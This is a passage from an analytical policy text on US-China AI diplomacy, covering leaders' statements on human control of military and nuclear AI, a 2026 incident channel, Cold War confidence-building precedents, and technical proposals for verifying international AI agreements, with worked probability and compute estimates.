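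The Lima wording covers less than the sentence the State Department had dropped. A president who personally orders a launch keeps control of "the decision", even if an AI system generated the warning of incoming missiles, estimated their number and ranked the possible responses. With ten minutes to decide, he might do little more than approve the system's recommendation. The word "informing" in the dropped sentence would have covered those earlier steps.

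The statement expressed the position of two leaders, one of whom had about two months left in office. It created no legal obligations, so a later president could abandon it, and nobody outside either country's nuclear forces could tell if that had happened.

### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks through a new AI dialogue. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue under the countries' trade talks and held the first session during consultations on 20–23 September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced that a second session would be held in November. They also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

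This time the two published texts matched almost word for word, which makes it harder for either side to deny later what it agreed to. The main difference was that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese wrote "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that neither text specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

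In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also suggested they might plan responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and to terrorists or criminals who use AI to make cyber or biological weapons. These dangers threaten both governments, so they are easier to discuss than either government's own weapons. Trump and Xi dealt with their armed forces separately, by agreeing to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

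The dialogue has senior leadership and regular contact because it is part of the trade talks, but neither a treasury secretary nor a vice premier for trade commands troops. It may also suffer when the trade talks go badly, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both leaders said this, they went well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

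Xinhua's official Chinese summary of the meeting is much vaguer. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but he did not mention military decisions. The summary presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement. It lists Trump's hopes for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", and records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

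| | Bessent's account | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| **Who takes the position** | Trump and Xi together | Xi |
| **What it covers** | Military decisions | AI in general |
| **What people must do** | Be "involved"; keep AI from acting alone in major military actions | Keep AI under human control |
| **Form** | A television interview | A published summary by the state news agency |

The two accounts are compatible. A government that involves people in every military decision would be keeping AI under human control, and official summaries often leave out sensitive subjects. But Xi could also have been thinking of civilian systems that escape their operators, as he seemed to be when he used similar words at the White House in September.

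No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same day, however, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin signed up to a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the AI agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

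Even Bessent's own wording is ambiguous. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack by 1,000 drones and each drone then picked its own targets, the attack would meet this version because a person launched it. It would probably fail the first version, which requires people to take part in *any* military decision. A commander could also argue that a single drone strike is not "major" and so needs nobody's approval.

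Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He noted that the PLA wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. A strict rule requiring a person to approve each step would slow decisions in both the American and Chinese armed forces, while a vague rule would not.

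### Conflicting signals

Three days before the meeting, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The interim rule increases scrutiny of exports to several other countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip might still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. China could still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip under licence.

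The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury was therefore restricting Chinese AI while its secretary, Bessent, led the talks on making AI safer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule.

Trump's statements were also mixed. VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but told the APEC summit "we have to be careful". Back at the White House, he announced "joint guardrails" with China and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. China called for human control while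 the PLA was looking for models that could support "intelligent attack".

Suppose a Chinese planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the American government is benign rather than aggressive. If 90% of benign governments and 80% of aggressive ones would make a statement like Bessent's, the statement alone should raise the planner's estimate only to 53%. If 50% of benign governments and 90% of aggressive ones would impose the chip rule, the planner should lower the estimate to 38% after seeing both signals.

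But a benign government might also restrict chips if it feared what the PLA would do with them. If 80% of benign governments would impose the rule, the two signals cancel out and the estimate stays at 50%. The planner's conclusion depends much more on how he interprets the chip rule than on Bessent's statement, because the rule reduces American companies' sales, whereas making the statement required no sacrifice.

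Bessent argued that the signals do not conflict. He told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and that this had "nothing to do" with keeping people involved in military operations. His position is reasonable, since two armies can compete for better weapons while both want to avoid an accidental war. The Lima meeting supports him to some extent, because Xi attacked American export controls there but still agreed to the nuclear statement. His argument is less convincing for a country that fears the other's lead itself, because chips affect how large that lead becomes.

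In the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials blamed the new restrictions on divisions within the American administration, and so had a reason to stay close to Trump. On her reading, Trump's friendliness is much better evidence about Trump than about the next president. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, warned in the same article that the summit would not change America's choice of strategic competition.

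### Confidence-building measures

The United States and China can both benefit from confidence-building measures without trusting each other's long-term intentions. Under such measures, governments exchange information or agree to rules of behaviour, without limiting weapons, to lower the risk of misreading each other. Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union show how this can work.

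The first was the hotline that the American and Soviet governments set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline carried typed text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of a mistranslation. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock.

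President Johnson used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, he told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate, not to join the war. The Soviet navy had ships in the eastern Mediterranean and could compare what Johnson said with what the aircraft did.

The second was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing each other at close range, and sometimes collided. The two navies promised to use agreed signals, to give several days' warning of exercises that could endanger shipping, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Officers reported violations through naval attachés and met every year to discuss them. The agreement had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a captain could see whether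 the other ship was aiming at him.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre proposed similar measures for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report. (Horowitz was working at the Pentagon when the State Department launched the Political Declaration.) Some proposals mainly involve talking, such as meetings between officers and a code of conduct for military AI. Others would make armed forces more open about how they test AI systems, so that rivals worry less about malfunctions. They also suggested strict human control of nuclear launches and a ban on nuclear-armed drones.

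Their closest equivalent to the 1972 agreement is a set of rules for incidents that involve autonomous ships, aircraft or vehicles. States might, for example, mark these machines as autonomous or keep them out of certain areas, though both measures work only for machines that people can see. Under such rules, if an unmanned boat rammed a patrol ship, the crew would know that a fault was possible, and their government would know whom to ask.

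Much of AI is software, with no ship or aircraft for another state to observe. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face struck a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could easily take it for an American cyberattack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could look like deliberate escalation between powers that distrust each other. American officials would have a strong reason to call Beijing, but unlike Johnson, they would have no aircraft that the other side could watch to check their account.

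Even a small improvement in such cases could matter. Suppose ten serious incidents happen each year, and each has a 5% chance of being mistaken for an attack. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a phone call halves the risk for each incident, the yearly chance falls to about 22%.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, draws on the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 as a precedent. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can keep talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit. But a government that uses talks as leverage may suspend them when they are most needed. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and did not resume them until 2024.

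*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the new channel to technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions, theft and misuse by criminals, and using it routinely so that it works in an emergency. It would leave attacks by governments to other channels. That would keep the conversations calm, but in the first hours of an incident officials may not know whether a government is responsible, and they would probably have to use the channel to find out.

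### What would make the statements costly

In their present form, the September dialogue and the Shenzhen agreement require neither government to give anything up or risk a penalty. The same was true of the statements before them, apart from China's modest concession in Lima. Governments could make their statements more credible by giving notice of what they do, letting others test their claims, or accepting a penalty for breaking their commitments. Neither government has agreed to any of the possible measures in the last column of the table.

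| Statement | Who is bound | What would make it costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Political Declaration, 2023** | Endorsing states, politically but not legally; not China | An annual public list of high-consequence systems and the officials who approved them |
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | Nobody | A fixed schedule and permanent staff, so that others notice a cancelled meeting |
| **Lima statement, November 2024** | Biden and Xi, politically | National laws requiring human action at named steps before a launch, and briefings on those steps |
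| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Both governments, but only to set it up | A deadline for reporting defined incidents, regular drills and a yearly review of failures |
| **Shenzhen agreement, November 2026** | Unclear, since no joint text exists | A written definition of "major military actions", and records of who approved each one |

The incident channel would be the easiest to strengthen. Suppose both sides had to report certain AI accidents within 24 hours. Neither could inspect the other, but each would learn about some accidents from victims, journalists or its own spies. If a government had a 30% chance of learning about any one accident, a rival that hid five would have an 83% chance of being caught at least once. The promise to report would then work as a tied-hands signal, because a government caught breaking it would lose its reputation.

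Officials could add a material penalty for poor reporting by withholding chip licences. The penalty would be weak at present because, according to Bessent, Chinese companies were ordering few H200s. It would also bring the trade dispute into a channel that works best without such disputes.

The Shenzhen agreement first needs definitions, because a state cannot break a rule that has no clear meaning. After that, domestic law could do more than another summit. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military's use of AI. Congress has not passed them, but if it did, a president could no longer abandon the principle by changing his mind, and American officials who broke the law could face consequences at home. A Chinese law would constrain China's leaders less, because they face a far weaker legislature and courts.

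The nuclear statement would be the hardest to verify, because a state that showed a rival exactly where people intervene in its launch procedures might also show how to disrupt them. The two governments could start with a general briefing, although it would prove little. Inspections of AI hardware and models raise the same conflict between openness and secrecy.

### Can unverified talks help?

Supporters of the talks argue that officials who meet regularly learn whom to call, what the other side means by its terms and which accidents worry it most. They do not usually claim that a statement proves good intentions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called a channel for sharing observations an important starting point, according to ThePrint. Analysts told CBS News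 that the working groups set up in September could help stop disputes from escalating, though the summit had produced no breakthrough.

Talks can also prepare for stronger measures. Negotiators cannot write rules for inspecting "autonomous" weapons until they agree on what the word means. A public statement also gives officials and legislators something to quote when their own government moves away from it. The other country's officials can quote it too. If China learned that the United States had put AI in charge of a nuclear decision, a Chinese official could cite the Lima statement and ask why.

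The contrary view is that a country in the trust dilemma has reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. With the scores used earlier, even a country that intends to race wants its rival to hold back, because it gets 3 if the rival does and only 2 if the rival races too. The economist Robert Aumann made this argument about such games in 1990. It applies well to a general promise of peaceful intentions but less well to a message about an accident, because both sides lose if they go to war by mistake. However, an attacker could also claim that its attack was a malfunction.

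Talks can also do harm if leaders mistake them for protection. A president who believes the Shenzhen agreement keeps people in charge of Chinese weapons might spend less on protecting his own forces from autonomous attack, or feel less need for a real agreement. A channel may also go unused. Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

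The case for talking is stronger than the case against it, as long as governments do not give up precautions in return. A call about a runaway AI system takes little effort and might prevent a mistake that could be catastrophic. But leaders' statements about their intentions will probably help far less than having duty officers available to answer such calls.

The new arrangements still depend heavily on the people who made them. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has only about two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. Trump and Xi were due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they issued a joint text on military AI there, even one sentence long, it would settle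 whether Xi accepts Bessent's account of what Xi had agreed to.

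## Verification, from the 1988 nuclear test experiment to AI

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty went unratified for 16 years because the two governments could not agree on how to verify that each was keeping its word. They settled the dispute after a 1988 experiment in which each side measured one of the other's explosions. Some researchers see the experiment as a model for AI, where governments have so far promised restraint without offering any way to check it.

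### Measuring each other's bombs

By the 1980s it was easy to detect a nuclear test from abroad. A seismic station in Norway had picked up a Soviet explosion of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Measuring a test's size, or yield, was difficult because the strength of the tremor also depends on the rock around the bomb. Even a good seismic estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.28 or more about a third of the time. A government that conducted a legal test of 150 kilotons could therefore easily appear to have cheated with one of 190.

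The United States preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushed it. They calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The method required foreign staff and equipment close to a live nuclear device.

At their summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test the verification techniques each side proposed, according to The American Presidency Project. They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each team brought its own instruments to both sites. An American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and was conducted only to demonstrate the monitors.

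Each side had to give up some secrets. Before the experiment, Americans had never seen Soviet yield data or rock samples from the Soviet test site. Instruments so near a bomb might also have revealed something about its design. Energy Department records in the National Archives list an "anti-intrusiveness device" for the experiment, presumably to limit what the visitors could learn.

Arms inspections of all kinds raised fears of spying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*, a Soviet defector claimed that officials touring American aircraft plants had worn adhesive soles to collect metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use. When foreign inspectors visited a Soviet chemical depot, their hosts brushed over the ground so that nobody could take samples.

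Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic data alone to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the results from instruments at the site. This supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. The Reagan administration took the results as support for its own proposal and said that Moscow should now accept the routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments now knew that more than one method worked, but they still had to choose between them.

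The United States and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible. The experiment was the first time that researchers from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought these personal contacts mattered more than the technical results. However, relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the experiment is good evidence that measurement can help governments that already want an agreement, but weaker evidence that it can make hostile governments want one.

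### Brundage's proposal for AI

The experiment inspired Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay he wrote before the American election of November 2024. (He had earlier co-written Askell and colleagues' paper on cooperation between developers.) By "benign" he means that a developer or user of AI is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence that:

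1. It will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that thieves could do so.
2. Its statements about how it assesses and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and what it forbids, are complete and accurate.
4. It is not planning to harm others on purpose, and any change of plan would become visible early enough for others to act.

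Inspectors could check a developer's statements against its records, but they cannot inspect a plan that exists only in somebody's head. Brundage therefore asks for early warning. This is a sensible substitute, although general-purpose AI shortens the warning, as described earlier. Even if a developer meets all four conditions, its government could later put its model to other uses.

Brundage's plan begins with deciding what information would reassure others without exposing trade secrets or private data, or weakening security. Governments would also keep track of computing power, since a country's known projects won't reassure anyone if it could be running a large secret one. They would then combine spying, agreed inspections, confidence-building measures and domestic regulation. Research would improve these tools, and prominent pilot projects would test them. Brundage wants the pilots to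 start with companies, but thinks armed forces might one day test each other's AI systems.

His main addition is a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who report, for example, a secret data centre built with black-market chips, a developer that shows auditors a different model from the one it uses, or an army that has broken its promise to keep people in control of lethal decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays for reports of financial fraud. Ideally the system would make few payments, because the expectation of being caught would deter potential cheats.

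Brundage recognises that rewards could encourage people to leak valuable technology, invent accusations, or arrange a violation to report it. Whistleblowers could also be in great danger, particularly if they expose a military project. An engineer who passes such information to a foreign body may face prison for espionage, and may have little use for money abroad if they cannot leave the country.

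### Two claims to check

Two reports from July 2025 examine how this could work in practice: *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Brundage helped to write both, so where they agree they are not fully independent.

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, each country's AI companies would confidentially declare their large collections of chips and the models, data and code they ran on them. Inspectors would then check whether the declared systems are as described and follow the rules, and whether any undeclared systems exist.

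Suppose two countries agree not to train their most advanced models on weapons data. A country that wanted to cheat could submit a false list of training data, or submit a true one and hope that nobody notices the forbidden files. It could also secretly train a model in a data centre that inspectors know about, or build a hidden one. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three violations but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the country would do best to build the data centre, and the whole scheme would be only about 30% reliable.

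That figure affects how much a country must trust its rival before restraining itself. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a country that restrained itself alone scored 0, so it had to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too. If it has a probability *d* of discovering that its rival is racing, early enough to join in and score 2, restraint alone is worth 2*d* on average, and the trust required falls to (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − 2*d*). The country still needs to be 58% sure of its rival when *d* is 30%, but only 29% sure when *d* is 80%. Imperfect verification can therefore be useful, provided it finds violations early enough for the country to respond.

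Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This limit spares small companies and universities from inspection, but it also leaves out much of what worries a foreign defence ministry, such as adapting a finished model for targeting. They acknowledge that small systems may often be enough for narrow military uses.

The table compares the main methods in the two reports.

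| Method | What it can show | Secrets at risk | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip accounting** | Whether chips have disappeared into a hidden data centre | Who owns chips, and where they are | Simple in principle; harder for chips already sold |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Whether the declared equipment is there and intact | Hardware, its weak points and the security around it | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods |
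| **On-chip mechanisms** | Which code and data produced a model | Little if they are secure; models and data if someone hacks them | On some chips already, but probably hackable |
| **Network taps** | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Models and data that pass through the tap | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Whether chips did more work than declared | When and how hard the chips worked | Could be added to existing chips; analysis unsolved |
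| **Neutral data centre** | Whether a declared model passes agreed tests | The model itself, if security fails | Both sides would have to design and build it |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Any kind of violation | Whatever staff know, unless rules limit the questions | Could start soonest; reliability unclear |
| **National intelligence** | Any kind of violation | Whatever the spies can get | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |

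### How many chips could a country hide?

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves only 40% of that in practice because it often has to wait for data:

- One chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- The run therefore takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds of one chip's time.
- With 10,000 hidden chips, it takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.
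- With 100,000 hidden chips, it takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

Four years would probably be too long for a government trying to overtake a rival, so it would need closer to 100,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, these would cost $3 billion. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so the government would have to hide one in every 15 to 20 chips from a year's production.

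Chip accounting could make it difficult to hide AI chips. Manufacturers would record each chip, and inspectors would ask owners to produce a random sample. If one chip in 20 were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 10,000 of 2 million were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 600 for the same chance. These odds assume that the list is complete and that owners can't present fakes. Chips sold before the accounting began and chips that a country makes in secret are serious gaps.

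The accounting would reveal the locations of a country's data centres, which a rival would need to know to bomb them. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. The comparison is encouraging, but a government that expects attacks on its data centres, as some do under mutual assured AI malfunction, may still prefer to keep their locations secret.

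Satellites could help find undeclared sites, but a country might build underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small buildings. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. But evasion carries its own risks. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and a government that hired one would give more people the chance to expose the project.

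The check also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years an equally capable model would take an eighth of the operations, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in about six months instead of four years. Faster chips would shorten the time further. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently prevent the development of a particular ability. They want governments to use it to watch the most advanced systems, and to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Limits on chip production could buy more time, but would have serious drawbacks.

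The calculation also covers little of what happens after training. A thousand chips would take about 40 years to complete the training run in the example, but they could use a finished model immediately. A government could steal a model, download an open one, or copy one that it had honestly declared. Even if inspectors were confident that nobody had secretly trained a new model, they would not know how an army was using existing ones.

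### Checking a known data centre

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and install cameras to see whether anyone removes or alters them. They can also study the building plans and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, but none of these methods shows what the chips are computing.

Power meters give a rough indication of what chips are doing. If a company declares a modest job but its chips use far more electricity than the job needs, they are probably doing something else as well. But small discrepancies are unavoidable. If the estimate could be 5% out in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the company could hide the work of 5,000. That is too few for the training run in the example, which would take them almost eight years. However, ten such data centres could hide the work of 50,000 chips, enough to finish the run in less than ten months.

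Inspectors could check that a declared training run took place by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on chips they trust and seeing whether the results roughly match. A clever cheat might prepare false records that pass this test, a problem researchers have not fully solved. Network taps would add another check by recording samples of the data that chips exchange.

On-chip mechanisms could be more precise. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved software, which can then record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret digital key. Some AI chips already have a related feature, confidential computing, which lets two parties run a test on private data and see only the result.

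Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component from Intel, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. A government could put far more effort into an attack, and might also control the factory that makes the chips. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

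Chips could even block forbidden work. They would then enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and a government might fear that a rival could use them to switch off its computers. One suggested safeguard is to require several countries to approve any such action.

Harack and colleagues propose to protect secrets with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. It would work as follows:

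1. Hardware in the developer's own data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.
2. The developer later sends the file, such as a model or its training data, to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the file matches the earlier code, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless one.
4. They run the other country's secret tests on it.
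5. Only the results leave the building.

This is the closest AI equivalent to the precautions of 1988, when each side wanted its rival to learn the yield of a bomb but not its design. It has a similar weakness, because both governments have to believe that the equipment does only what its designers claim. They would also have to agree on where to put the data centre and what would happen to it if one of them withdrew.

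The two reports differ somewhat on how soon these checks could work. Harack and colleagues think countries could design and install off-chip hardware quickly, perhaps after only several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues expect governments could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress, and they point out that precise monitoring might need millions of devices. The more cautious view is safer for a defence planner, because a check that a rival can secretly defeat may be worse than no check at all.

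### Staff and spies

People who work on AI could reveal violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. A government that entrusted the secret work to 20 carefully chosen people would cut that chance to about 18%. As AI does more of the programming, it could further reduce the number of people who need to know.

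Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer can't easily stop someone from speaking. Inspectors could also interview people who don't want to reveal anything, and look for contradictions between their accounts. To protect other secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow list of questions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

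Spying doesn't need the other country's consent. International nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that finds a violation this way may be unwilling to show its evidence, and other countries may suspect that its accusation is politically motivated. Smaller countries would have to rely on what larger ones tell them.

These methods also support the technical ones. A government that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to find the weak points, and any of them might reveal the plan.

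### What could be verified, and when

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources, for instance in a joint research project. They thought rules for computation in data centres were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They rated verification for AI-enabled weapons as very limited in 2025 and still limited after five years.

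This is a problem for governments that want to reassure each other about military AI, because their rivals worry most about weapons. Inspectors can count drones, but an army is unlikely to let foreigners examine the software that controls them. An agreement on data centres would still help if the main fear were a secret superintelligence project. It would do much less to verify the promise to keep people involved in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

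Governments can already prepare for foreign inspections of AI data centres by keeping the centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Inspectors could then one day visit without seeing that equipment. A country that puts its largest data centres inside military bases makes such visits much harder, whatever it intends to use the centres for.

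### Research that rivals could do together

In 1988 both governments trusted the results partly because their own scientists had helped to produce them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for AI safety topics on which rivals could work together in a similar way. They identify four risks:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them safer but also more useful.
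- It could help a rival to catch up.
- It could expose other national secrets. Scientists can't easily study how AI might attack a power grid without discussing the grid's weak points.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the easier topics for rival states to work on together, because a method that confirms how much computing power a company used does little to improve anyone's models. The most serious danger is that a country could secretly build a back door into a verification tool and pretend to comply for years. The researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

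Common protocols are the other promising topic, since they mostly record what all sides already know. For example, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident. The American and Chinese governments did not define this when they announced their incident channel. Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner could use them for almost anything. Joint tests of dangerous abilities are also harder, since a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain secrets.

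States have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the bombs. Scientists in the United States and China work together on AI more than scientists in any other two countries, so many of the contacts needed to share AI safety technology already exist.

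### Pilot projects

Some parts of the scheme have had early trials. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute piloted the use of confidential computing for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. The six METR evaluators who began work inside Anthropic in October 2026 are testing an approach closer to the scheme's personnel methods.

In both cases the company wanted the project to succeed. A government that meant to cheat would behave very differently, so these pilots are better evidence that the methods can protect secrets than that they can catch violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises in which people try to evade the checks. Baker and colleagues want expert attackers to test each tool before mass production.

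Funding for AI verification research has been scarce. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one kind of verification hardware, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more in 2025 for this and related work. Even at the upper end, the total is less than the 1988 Nevada explosion alone cost, before adjusting for inflation.

An AI version of that experiment could be fairly modest. The United States and China could each train a model of an agreed size on public data, in a data centre with nothing secret in it, while teams from both countries attached their own meters. On some days the hosts could secretly run extra work to see whether the visitors noticed. The two governments would learn how accurate their instruments were and how easily a host could fool them, but not whether the other country had a second data centre.

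## A proposal for American restraint

Inspectors could one day tell China which AI systems the United States had built, but not how it would use them if it gained an overwhelming lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that if the United States won an AI race, it could promise to leave China alone. By then, however, it would have little to fear from breaking that promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do beforehand to make such a promise believable.

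They want to prevent a war in which a rival attacks the United States for fear of what it will become. Their answer is restraint, a strategy of showing that the United States would not threaten other states' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They call such a threat "trampling". Restraint asks less of the United States than Katzke and Futerman do, because the country could still build superintelligence and compete with China for markets and allies. (CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses the same word more broadly, for a foreign policy that favours diplomacy and trade over military force.)

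### Power shifts and changes of mind

A promise the United States makes today has to hold in a future where the country is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If a government behaves well while others can punish it, that is weak evidence that it would behave well once they can't. The punishments may also deter less. If AI makes the American economy many times larger, a loss of $100 billion that would hurt today might become a minor expense.

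The problem is an extreme case of a more general one that Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro describe in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, and conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint.

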